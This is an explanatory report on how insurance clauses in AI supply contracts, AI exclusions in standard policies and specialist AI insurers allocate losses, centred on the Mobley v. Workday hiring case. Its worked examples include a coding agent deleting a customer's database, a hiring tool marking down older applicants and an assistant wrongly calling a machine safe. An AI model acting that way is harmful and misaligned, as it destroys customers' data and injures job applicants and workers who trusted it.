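# Insurance requirements in AI supply contracts as a way to make AI safer

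## Who pays when a purchased AI system causes harm

An insurance requirement in an AI supply contract is a clause in which the buyer requires the seller to carry insurance against harm or failure that the product causes. Companies have long put such clauses into contracts with builders, hauliers and software suppliers, and some now write them for AI. Their basic purpose is to make sure money is available when something goes wrong. Some argue that they also make AI safer, because an insurer that would have to pay for a seller's mistakes will ask how the seller avoids them, and may charge more or refuse cover if the answer is poor. Both purposes depend on who has to pay for the harm in the first place.

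### From the developer to the rejected applicant

Four parties are involved when an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applications. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. An AI vendor builds the ranking tool on one of those models and sells it to businesses. The employer is the customer, which buys and uses the tool. If the tool ranks an application so low that no recruiter opens it, the applicant is a third party, someone the AI harms who never signed the supply contract and had no say in its terms.

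If the tool marks down older or Black applicants, their most obvious target is the employer, since anti-discrimination law binds employers first. *Mobley v. Workday*, a Californian case, concerns whether applicants can also hold the vendor liable. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* recounts how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday and none of the employers. US employment law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Mobley argues that a company makes a vendor its agent by handing over its screening. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the suit go ahead on that theory. Mobley alleges that the software took part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others. The judge said that the seller of a spreadsheet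 program would not be an agent if an employer used the program to filter out everyone over forty. Chang favours the theory and would apply it according to how much of the decision the employer has delegated, so a ranking that recruiters may override but almost never do counts as a decision.

Workday rejects all of this. In filings of 10 November 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer turns on and configures the features. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027. The judge refused Workday an early appeal in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so higher courts are unlikely to settle the point soon.

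The agency theory is weaker for companies further up the supply chain. Chang argues that a company which only publishes a model's weights, for others to run themselves, is not the employer's agent, because the employer never delegated anything to it. The case is less clear for a frontier developer that rents its model to the vendor, but it looks more like a tool supplier, since the vendor designed the ranking and the employer chose to rely on it.

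Contracts then divide the loss among the companies. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from specified claims. A vendor might, for example, indemnify the employer against discrimination suits over the tool. A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other under the contract. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, the law firm Honigman's advice to companies that buy AI, puts the usual cap at twelve months of fees, indemnities included. Under that cap, a customer that pays $100,000 a year can recover at most $100,000. The firm relies on a study by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and Testudo, which sells AI insurance, and both gain when buyers worry about gaps in coverage. However, a reader can check the cap in any particular contract.

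The liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. A job applicant who sues the vendor directly can claim the full loss, and if the court holds both companies liable, they will argue over who indemnifies whom. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns employers to expect such disputes from the Workday ruling.

### What an insurance policy adds

Suppose the applicants sue only the employer and win $3 million, and the vendor has promised to indemnify the employer for such claims. The vendor is a small company that could pay at most $300,000 before it failed. It may also have liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder is legally liable for harm to others. The vendor pays a yearly premium, and the insurer agrees to pay claims up to a limit of $1 million after the vendor has paid a deductible of $50,000. Assume that the policy covers the indemnity. The figures are invented,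 apart from the $100,000 cap.

| Contract and cover | Vendor pays | Vendor's insurer pays | Employer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $100,000, no insurance | $100,000 | nothing | $2.9 million |
| Cap of $100,000, insured | $50,000 | $50,000 | $2.9 million |
| Cap of $2 million, no insurance | $300,000 | nothing | $2.7 million |
| Cap of $2 million, insured | $300,000 | $1 million | $1.7 million |

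Under the low cap, insurance changes nothing for the employer, because the vendor never owes enough for the policy to matter. Raising the cap to $2 million without insurance gains the employer only $200,000, since the vendor runs out of money. Only a higher cap combined with insurance shifts a large part of the loss away from the employer. If the applicants had sued only the vendor, they would have borne the last row's $1.7 million shortfall instead of the employer. This is one way a clause written for the customer can help people outside the contract.

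The limit may also have to cover more claims than one customer expects. Insurers usually set an aggregate limit, which caps what they will pay over the whole policy period, and claims from all of the vendor's customers count towards it. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. A fault in a product sold that widely could exhaust the policy before most claims arrive.

A policy's exclusions are the kinds of loss the insurer won't pay for, and some insurers now exclude AI. If the vendor's policy excluded discrimination or AI, the outcome in the last row of the table would be the same as in the third. The insurer sets these terms through underwriting, in which it assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. For the ranking tool, an underwriter might ask how the vendor tests for differences between age groups and what happens when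 the frontier developer changes the underlying model. The insurer also buys reinsurance, which passes part of its risk to another insurer, so a reinsurer that is reluctant to cover AI risk can limit the coverage available to the vendor.

Performance insurance, by contrast, pays without a lawsuit when an AI system falls short of a measured standard that its vendor promised, for example that its ranking of applicants will agree with a panel of experienced recruiters in nine cases out of ten. But a tool could meet that standard and still discriminate if the recruiters on the panel did, and performance insurance would then pay nothing even if applicants sued. An employer worried about lawsuits therefore needs different cover from one worried about paying for a useless tool.

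Honigman argues that the employer's own insurance will seldom help, because technology errors insurance is meant for companies that supply technology, cyber policies concentrate on data breaches, and general liability policies typically exclude technology-related professional services. The vendor's indemnity may then be the customer's only protection. This probably goes too far for a hiring tool, because the firm does not discuss employment practices insurance, which US employers commonly buy against discrimination claims. An employer should read that policy before concluding that the vendor's indemnity is its only protection.

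### Care, and companies with little to lose

Insurance can make the insured less careful. A vendor whose policy covers everything above the first $50,000 of a claim, up to a limit, has less reason to spend money on testing than one that bears the whole claim. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to reduce it with deductibles, premiums that rise with the risk, and conditions that the insured must meet to keep its cover.

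The small vendor in the example has the opposite problem. It is judgment-proof, which means it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. A $3 million verdict and a $30 million verdict would both take its $300,000 and put it out of business, so it has little financial reason to take extra care to prevent the larger harm. Insurance may make such a vendor more careful. If the insurer prices the policy well, the vendor pays every year for risks that others would otherwise bear, and pays less once it reduces them. This effect stops at the policy limit, because the insurer does not pay for losses above it. For a rich vendor that could have paid its own claims, the same policy is more likely to weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

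Insurance requirements can make AI safer only if the insured would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI told a Californian working group on frontier models that companies which do not expect to be liable have no reason to insure against harming others, and too little reason to prevent it (Weil and Arnold 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). Forcing these companies by law to buy insurance does not solve the problem, because if gaps in the law or weak enforcement mean that claims never come, premiums will no longer reflect the risk. Weil has long argued for more liability, but this point does not depend on that view. A contract can supply some of the missing liability, as the indemnity does in the example, though only towards the other party to the contract.

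The tort scholar Mark Geistfeld, in a paper whose abstract Robinette reproduces, objects to making AI companies pay for all the injuries they cause regardless of fault. Many victims already have health insurance, so the company's liability insurance would cover the same injuries a second time and raise prices for everyone. The safety gained might not be worth that cost. The objection is strongest for bodily injury. Few people are insured against being wrongly screened out of a job, so in the hiring case the company's insurance would duplicate little existing cover.

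### The law in December 2026

In the United States, courts are applying older law to AI case by case, as in *Mobley*, while some states add their own rules. California's October 2025 rules treat anyone who performs an employer's usual functions on its behalf, including through an automated system, as the employer's agent. EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, on *liability for defective products* (2024), from 9 December 2026. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, against centre-right opposition, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

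Not every EU state will have its law ready in time. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished putting the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. The German Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market after 8 December.

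The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault and treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. A vendor that sells the product under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The frontier developer can also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the injured person may then claim full compensation from either company. That person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the person has shown that it is likely.

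The directive changes little for the rejected applicant. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than purely professional property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination or pure financial loss alone does not qualify for compensation. An applicant in Berlin will have to rely on other law, and so will an employer whose tool cost it money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes a comparable case in banking, where JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from its AI agent. The directive does not cover those financial losses either. The change is much larger for a vendor of medical or driving software, whose customers have more reason to ask how it would pay compensation.

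### Five links from a contract clause to safer AI

The argument that insurance requirements improve safety needs five things to happen in turn. For the hiring tool they would run as follows.

1. The customer demands cover. The employer will not buy the tool unless the vendor has insurance that responds to discrimination claims.
2. The vendor must buy it. Without the policy it loses the sale, provided that the employer holds to its demand.
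3. The insurer sets conditions. It asks for tests of the tool across age and racial groups, say, and for a person to review rejections.
4. The vendor changes its practice. It runs tests it would not otherwise have run, and repairs what they turn up.
5. The frontier developer changes its own. The vendor or the insurer presses it for evidence about the model, or the vendor moves to a model that is easier to insure.

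*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes a similar idea, though there the pressure begins with insurers withdrawing from AI rather than with customers. It cites the trade body techUK's view that safer systems should earn lower premiums, which would give companies a commercial reason to build them. The article offers little evidence that this has begun. It relies mostly on advice about audit trails and human control that people in the industry have posted online, and it names no vendor that changed a product to obtain cover. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, warns in the article that smaller European firms may give up on AI if insurance becomes too expensive. That would reduce some harm, but by reducing the use of AI rather than by making it safer.

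Even if insurance requirements did push vendors to make AI safer, they would push toward what the direct customer wants. An employer chooses cover for its own possible losses, chiefly claims against it and the cost of defending them. It has no particular reason to pay more for a tool so that the vendor can compensate people who will never sue. There may be many such people. More than 15,000 have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday, and the company replies that for the great majority there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. Although anyone the software did not score has lost nothing to it, if it did score people who cannot show it, the harm is real but produces no claim, and neither the employer nor the insurer has a financial reason to look for it.

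## Checking what a vendor's ordinary insurance still covers

When a customer asks an AI vendor for proof of insurance, the vendor usually shows general business policies that do not mention AI. These may still cover AI losses, which is known as silent cover. For example, an insurer that has promised to pay for bodily injury, without limiting the causes, has to pay when an AI system causes the injury. *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (Souter, 2026) summarises a report by the broker Gallagher that found most policy wordings did not specifically address the use of AI. But insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, so the customer has to check what kind of loss each policy covers and whether it excludes losses caused by AI.

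### What each policy pays for

The standard US form of commercial general liability insurance has two main parts. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage caused by the insured, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs that includes defamation and copyright infringement in an advertisement. A purely financial loss fits neither part, so general liability insurance pays for little of what goes wrong with office software.

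Technology errors and omissions insurance matters more for an AI vendor, because it pays when a mistake in the vendor's product or service costs somebody money. In *Old Policies for New Technology*, the law firm Ropes & Gray considers it a better fit for false AI output than cyber insurance, but warns that insurers did not write these policies with the probabilistic output of language models in mind. A model that answers wrongly once in a hundred times may be working as designed, and the insurer could then dispute that the vendor made an error. There is some evidence that the market has treated these policies as covering AI. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, had a commercial reason to say that they don't cover vendors of generative AI, but it planned at first not to sell to those vendors because it considered them already covered, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability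 Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Cyber insurance covers data breaches, hacking and scams. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, calls it the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks, and some insurers have confirmed in writing that they will pay for deepfake fraud and AI-driven attacks. But those are cases where a criminal uses AI against the insured. A vendor whose own model gives a wrong answer has suffered no breach, and Ropes & Gray says such errors will not usually trigger a cyber policy.

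Directors' and officers' liability insurance pays when investors or regulators pursue a company's leaders. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), it may cover claims that a company overstated what its AI can do. It does not compensate customers for a defective product, whatever the policy limit.

Insurers seem to pay some AI claims under these policies. In a survey by *Gallagher Re*, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and respondents reported that insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. These figures are based on recollections rather than a count of claims, and the unpaid part may be due to deductibles and limits as much as to gaps in the policy wording.

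### The standard exclusions of January 2026

Most US general liability insurers base their policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO made three AI exclusions available as endorsements, which are pages that change a policy. Each insurer decides whether to attach one. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces their wording.

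| Form | What it changes | What it removes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverage A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products/completed operations part | Bodily injury and property damage |

A vendor with only CG 40 48 on its policy still has silent cover for physical injuries. CG 35 08 (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025) changes only the products/completed operations part, which covers harm from products after they are sold and from work after it is finished. Some companies buy that part separately, so a customer should look for the exclusion there too. None of the three forms changes an errors and omissions policy or a cyber policy.

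ISO defines generative AI as any system or model that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", and gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a hiring tool that produces only a score is less clear. Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, contrasts generative AI with "regular" AI that processes data and makes decisions. On that view the exclusion doesn't apply to a scoring tool, though an insurer could reply that a score is a response. The insurer has a better argument if the vendor built the tool on a frontier developer's language model, because the definition depends on what the model can create, and the model can write text even if the vendor uses it only to score.

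How closely a claim must be connected to AI for an exclusion to apply depends on the phrase "arising out of." *August 2025 Insurance Update* (Tugander and Mann, 2025) explains that courts often read this phrase in exclusions as a "but for" test, under which the exclusion applies if the injury would not have happened without the excluded thing. In a Texas case, people sued the insured for negligence over a shooting at a rave. The insured had shot nobody, but an exclusion for assault and battery still applied because the claim originated in the shooting. By the same reasoning, an injured person's claim that a vendor tested carelessly may still arise out of generative AI.

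In *What construction companies should know*, the broker Gallagher warns that an insurer may invoke an AI exclusion even if people reviewed the AI's work. Its example is a drawing made with AI help that the project's own staff checked and approved, but that contains an error that contributes to a structural failure. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) quotes Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, who says an insurer could also argue that the exclusion applies to a later claim from a contractor who used AI for a single estimate.

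### Broader wording from individual insurers

W.R. Berkley, a US insurer, has written what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley intends it for directors' and officers', fiduciary, and errors and omissions policies. An AI vendor's customers mostly depend on the last of these. The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". It defines AI to include systems that infer how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", so it would not matter whether a hiring score counts as generative. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a commentary by lawyers who act for policyholders, points out that a literal reading would include machine assistance that companies have used for years. The exclusion also bars claims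 over statements about AI and breaches of AI laws.

Hamilton, another insurer, limits its exclusion to generative AI but applies it to claims "in any way involving" the technology's use. That phrase is broader than "arising out of" because AI can be involved in a loss without causing it. Haynes Boone, a law firm, found similar wording in an actual policy, where it applied to the use of generative AI "by the 'insured'". Under that wording, if the customer was using the tool when the loss occurred, the vendor can argue that the exclusion does not apply, though the insurer would probably answer that a vendor uses the model whenever it runs the service. Haynes Boone advises negotiating the wording, and a vendor has more reason to do so when a customer has made the sale depend on it.

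### How courts may read the exclusions

Courts generally interpret ambiguous policy wording against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and most policyholders had little chance to change it. Policyholder Pulse describes several consequences. Courts read promises of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, so an insurer has to show that a claim "plainly and clearly" falls within the exclusion. If a lawsuit includes both excluded allegations and ones the policy might cover, the insurer generally has to pay to defend the whole suit. Courts have also refused to read an exclusion so broadly that the policyholder would have almost no cover.

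How much this helps depends on the policy. An AI vendor whose errors policy has Berkley's exclusion can argue that it paid for nothing, since nearly every claim against it will involve AI. It would struggle to make that argument about CG 40 47, because its general liability insurer still pays if a visitor slips in the lobby. The rule about ambiguity also helps little where the wording is broad but clear, as the Texas case shows. Vendors may do better to dispute whether their system is generative than whether it caused the loss.

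Older policies may offer another way to recover. Policyholder Pulse argues that if insurers needed a new exclusion in 2026, their earlier policies probably covered AI. According to PropertyCasualty360, ISO's view is that general liability policies were never meant to cover AI risks and that the new exclusions clarify this. But the article also accepts that adding them will generally reduce coverage, which supports the policyholder's argument. That argument is useful mainly for general liability, where most policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the claim comes later. Errors and omissions policies and cyber policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, so an exclusion added at renewal can remove cover for products the vendor has already delivered.

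Carrier Management quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, as saying that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret AI exclusions. A customer should not count on the first such case being decided in favor of coverage, particularly as the dispute would be between the vendor and its insurer.

### How many policies have changed

The most widely repeated figure comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance and counted filings with state regulators. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026 (Rosanes, 2026). Of these, 2,369 were in force, meaning that an insurer may now use the exclusion in that state. One insurer that files in every state can produce dozens of records, and a single record could change no policies or many thousands. The count therefore doesn't support the article's headline,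 *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Rosanes does name five large groups that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April: Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG.

There is much less evidence about the policies themselves. In October 2025 few policies, if any, contained the exclusions, according to The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025). Before the forms took effect, Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, which would have created demand for Testudo's own product. In April 2026 John Farley, a broker at Gallagher, said only that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt them, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (2026). Gallagher has since said that the exclusions have started to appear in general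 liability policies, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Insurers have also begun to add exclusions and lower limits for AI losses to cyber, professional indemnity and directors' policies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP offers underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, believes that many companies have lost cover without knowing it. She also cautions, in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that an insurer that has filed an exclusion has not necessarily applied it.

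Insurers also have reasons not to add broad AI exclusions. McMullin notes that a policy with a sweeping exclusion is harder to sell when most businesses use AI. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers would be expected to oppose such exclusions because they work for the companies that buy insurance. Wide adoption seems likely but has not been shown, and a customer can find out whether its own vendor's policies exclude AI only by checking those policies.

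### Four losses and $12 million of insurance

Suppose a vendor sells several AI tools built on language models and shows a customer $2 million of general liability, $5 million of errors and omissions and $5 million of cyber cover. Four things go wrong in different years:

- An assistant gives a customer's clients false tax advice, and they pay penalties.
- A hiring tool marks down older applicants.
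- A coding agent deletes a customer's database, using access that the customer had given it.
- A maintenance assistant tells a worker that a machine is safe to open, and the machine crushes the worker's hand.

Each leads to a valid claim of $3 million against the vendor. The figures are invented, and the table ignores deductibles and legal costs.

| Loss | No AI exclusions | CG 40 47 on general liability | Broad AI exclusions on all three policies |
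|---|---|---|---|
| False advice | Errors insurer probably pays $3 million | No change | Probably nothing |
| Biased hiring tool | Errors insurer pays $3 million, or nothing if the policy excludes discrimination | No change | Probably nothing |
| Deleted database | Errors insurer probably pays $3 million | No change | Probably nothing |
| Physical injury | General liability insurer pays up to $2 million | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

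The $12 million is never available for one loss. The cyber insurer probably pays for none of the four, since nobody broke into anything, though it might pay for the database if an attacker had taken control of the agent. The general liability insurer won't pay for the database, because the standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?* (Karg, 2026) reports that many businesses have long assumed that general liability might help with digital losses.

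Coverage for the hiring tool is the least certain, even without an AI exclusion. Fenwick explains that the legal nature of the claim usually determines which policy applies. If the employer sues the vendor over defective software, the claim fits the errors policy. If applicants sue for discrimination, it looks more like an employment practices claim, and the vendor has shown no policy of that kind. Rewording the complaint can move a claim from one policy to another, but an AI exclusion depends on the technology involved, which rewording doesn't change.

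CG 40 47 changes the result for only one of the four, the physical injury. Errors policies commonly exclude bodily injury, so the worker can't collect from that policy's $5 million. Even without the AI exclusion, $1 million would remain unpaid, and the general liability insurer might refuse to pay the rest by calling the assistant's advice a professional service. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, says in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that the industry is still working out whether such an injury belongs under general liability or cyber insurance.

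The last column is marked "probably" because a claim can allege both an AI failure and an ordinary one. The customer with the deleted database might also allege that the vendor's engineers had failed to keep the backups they promised. If a court treats the missing backups as a separate failure, the errors insurer may have to defend the suit and perhaps pay. Under the "but for" reading, the insurer would pay nothing, because the missing backups did no harm until the agent deleted the data.

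### The customer's own policies

The customer's own policies may contain the same exclusions. CG 40 47 applies no matter whose AI caused the injury, so a factory with that form on its policy could lose cover for the crushed hand if the injured person was a visitor or contractor. An employment practices policy may not cover claims by rejected applicants, since Fenwick reports "absolute" AI exclusions in those policies too. Honigman adds that a customer's professional liability policy may exclude claims arising from reliance on another company's AI.

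Insurance is more likely to cover the database case. Jones Day thinks cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption when an AI system fails. A customer whose own cyber policy covers accidental system failures could claim for its lost income. Some customers instead ask the vendor to name them as an additional insured, which lets them claim directly on the vendor's policy. Honigman points out that this doesn't cover them for anything the policy excludes.

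### The earlier change in cyber insurance

Insurers have dealt with silent cover before. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Arising Out of AI?* that about twenty years ago, insurers found they were paying for hacking and data breaches under ordinary property and liability policies, although nobody had priced those risks. They added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same pattern happening faster with AI.

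When ISO dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Replacement cover for AI risk is less developed. In August 2026, Trades Coverage found no AI product to fill the gap in the "admitted" market, where state-licensed insurers sell policies on terms filed with the regulator. Specialist AI policies are available outside that market.

Silent cover is a weak safety measure because an insurer that never considered the AI risk has not asked how the vendor controls it and does not lower the premium when the vendor tests more. An exclusion makes the vendor bear its own losses, but that does little to encourage care if the vendor has too few assets to pay them. Insurers' questions can improve safety only after insurers name the AI risk and price it.

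The usual questions about cyber risk will not be enough. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She judged that standard cyber precautions would not have prevented or reduced the harm in 329 of them, and would have partly helped in the other 28. Kenneally classified the incidents herself and runs a company that would benefit from the finding, but her reasoning is easy to follow. A login check can confirm that a coding agent has permission to enter a database, but not that the agent should delete the database.

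## Choosing among AI liability policies and performance guarantees

Some insurers now sell affirmative cover, which explicitly insures AI losses and so avoids disputes over whether older policy wording covers them. This cover includes liability insurance and performance insurance, which can pay without a lawsuit. Almost all public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them, so records of claims paid are much harder to find than descriptions of the cover promised.

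### What Armilla's policy covers

Armilla AI, a Toronto company, sells AI liability insurance as a "coverholder" at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. This means that Lloyd's underwriters let it assess risks and issue policies on their behalf. The insurers behind it, including Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex, pay the claims. According to Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, both AI vendors and companies that use AI can buy the policy through brokers in the United States and Canada. It lists six kinds of insured loss:

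- financial loss that an AI error or hallucination causes to others
- claims over what the AI produces, such as defamation or a disclosed trade secret
- wrong decisions by AI agents, and failures to pass a problem to a person
- leaks of private data without a hack
- damage to other people's property
- legal costs and fines when regulators investigate an underperforming system

Of the four losses in the previous section, the false tax advice clearly falls under this policy, and the deleted database probably does too, as an agent's mistake. Cover for the biased hiring tool is less certain. The list doesn't mention discrimination, but Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* (2026), another page on the company's site, says the policy responds to "discriminatory output". The crushed hand doesn't fit any of the six items, because the only physical harm listed is property damage. A vendor with CG 40 47 on its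 general liability policy could buy this policy as well and still have no cover for the injury.

The policy pays up to $25 million in total for each insured but only $5 million for each model. A vendor with a single product therefore has $5 million in coverage, and three $3 million claims over that product in one year would leave $4 million unpaid. If a vendor sells five tools built on the same frontier developer's model, the policy's definition of "model" determines whether the tools share one $5 million limit or each have their own.

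A wrong answer may not be enough to trigger the AI liability policy that Chaucer and Armilla launched in 2025. Insurance Journal's *Chaucer Launches Standalone TPL Cover for AI Underperformance* (2025) described it as cover for "mechanical underperformance", including hallucinations, performance that worsens over time, and other departures from expected behaviour. In one example claim on Armilla's site, a purchasing agent falls below an accuracy figure listed in the policy. If every claim required such a shortfall, the policy might not pay for one disastrous answer from a model whose average accuracy stayed good. The other examples include no such figure, so a buyer has to check the wording. Armilla publishes no price or paid claim, and its product page doesn't list the exclusions.

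Armilla and Chaucer also sell their policies together, under the name Vanguard AI. According to Chaucer's February 2026 announcement, its cyber and technology errors policy pays for breaches, ransomware, outages and faulty technology services, while Armilla's pays for losses from the model's behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred". A claim would go to Armilla's policy if a coding agent deleted a database on its own, but to Chaucer's if an attacker had taken control of the agent. The two companies have agreed rules for dividing a loss that involves both policies, which should reduce the risk that each tells the vendor to claim from the other, but the announcement doesn't give the rules. The limit for AI losses is $25 million or more, separate from the $10 million limit for cyber losses, so an AI claim doesn't use up the cyber cover.

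### Testudo and the insurers of AI agents

Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, insures companies that use generative AI against claims over the AI's output, including legal costs. Atrium, which shares the risk with Apollo and QBE, gives a limit of $9.25 million per insured. The policy is meant to replace the coverage that exclusions such as CG 40 47 remove. Testudo planned at first not to sell to vendors of generative AI, so a customer's vendor may not be able to buy the policy, but the customer may be able to buy it for its own use of the tool.

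Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour, based on the applicant's line of business, what it uses AI for and whose model it uses. That speed helps a company trying to close a sale, but it leaves no time to test the system. Armilla says it bases its prices on a technical review of each system, but it also offers to start cover within 24 hours, so the review cannot always be long.

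The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures both vendors and users of AI agents, and bases its prices partly on how an agent performs in an audit against the company's own standard, AIUC-1. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) gives two examples of failures, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. When AIUC launched in July 2025, it would not name the insurers it worked with. It has since insured ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, but has not published its general limits, exclusions or prices.

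Harbor sells monitoring and insurance together to banks, insurers and other regulated companies. Its software lists a company's AI agents, measures each one's risk, and blocks decisions that break the company's rules. Harbor then insures the remaining risk. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) names Harbor's investors but no insurer, coverage limit or price. The $10 million is for building the business, so a buyer still needs to know who would pay a claim. Klaimee, founded in 2026, also scores agents and then insures them. According to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*, another firm, Algorithmic Insurance Services, arranges the insurers that back Klaimee's coverage.

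### Products from larger insurers

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI since 2018, now under the aiSure brand. Most of this is performance insurance, but Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes liability cover for discrimination lawsuits, such as those over the screening of job applications, and for copyright claims over AI output that closely resembles a protected work. An employer that uses an AI hiring tool could seek its own discrimination cover instead of relying on the vendor's policy. Munich Re says it tailors limits to each client, and it publishes none for these liability covers.

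Its subsidiary HSB introduced an AI liability product in March 2026. AgentInsured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), a guide with no named author, reports that it covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from a business's use of AI. CG 40 47 excludes those losses, so this product comes closest to covering the crushed hand. But HSB sells it only to small firms, and only through other insurers as an addition to their policies.

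The same guide describes a simpler approach by Counterpart, a US insurer of professionals, which has added AI wording to its existing professional and technology errors policies. The vendor then deals with one insurer and has no boundary between policies to dispute. But AI claims and ordinary ones may draw on the same limit.

Some insurance described as AI cover doesn't cover faulty AI products. For example, Coalition added deepfake cover to its cyber policies in December 2025. IAPP describes it as paying for forensic work, help with taking the fake down and crisis communications after a deepfake harms a company's reputation.

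| Product | Main buyers | Published limit | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | AI vendors and users | $25 million in total, $5 million per model | Lloyd's underwriters and other insurers, including Chaucer, AXIS and Convex |
| Vanguard AI | Organisations that want cyber and AI cover together | $25 million or more for AI, $10 million for cyber | Chaucer for cyber and technology errors, Lloyd's underwriters for AI |
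| Testudo | Users of generative AI | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |
| AIUC | Vendors and users of AI agents | None found | Not named at launch |
| Harbor | Regulated companies that use agents | None found | Not named |
| aiSure through Mosaic | Vendors that guarantee performance | 15 million euros or dollars | Mosaic, with Munich Re |

### Prices and the size of the market

AgentInsured puts the yearly premium for a $5 million limit at roughly $15,000 to $45,000, but warns that this is an observation about a young market. If 200 vendors each paid $30,000 to the same insurer, it would collect $6 million, enough to pay one full claim with $1 million left over. An insurer that charges such prices must either expect large claims to be very rare or plan to raise prices after the first few.

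Buyers can get larger limits when several insurers each take a layer of the risk. AgentInsured says that buyers with good documentation can reach $50 million or more this way. That is probably enough for most disputes between a business and its software supplier, but not for the largest AI claims. Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement, which Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls the largest in history, cost $1.5 billion, sixty times Armilla's top limit.

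Forecasts of the market's size differ too widely to be of much help. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted $500 billion by 2030, while AgentInsured cites a market research firm's projection of $4.8 billion by 2032. The two may count different policies, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold gap. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. AIUC led the report and would gain from such a market, but they also acknowledge that most of the risk from AI agents is still in silent cover.

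### Evidence of demand

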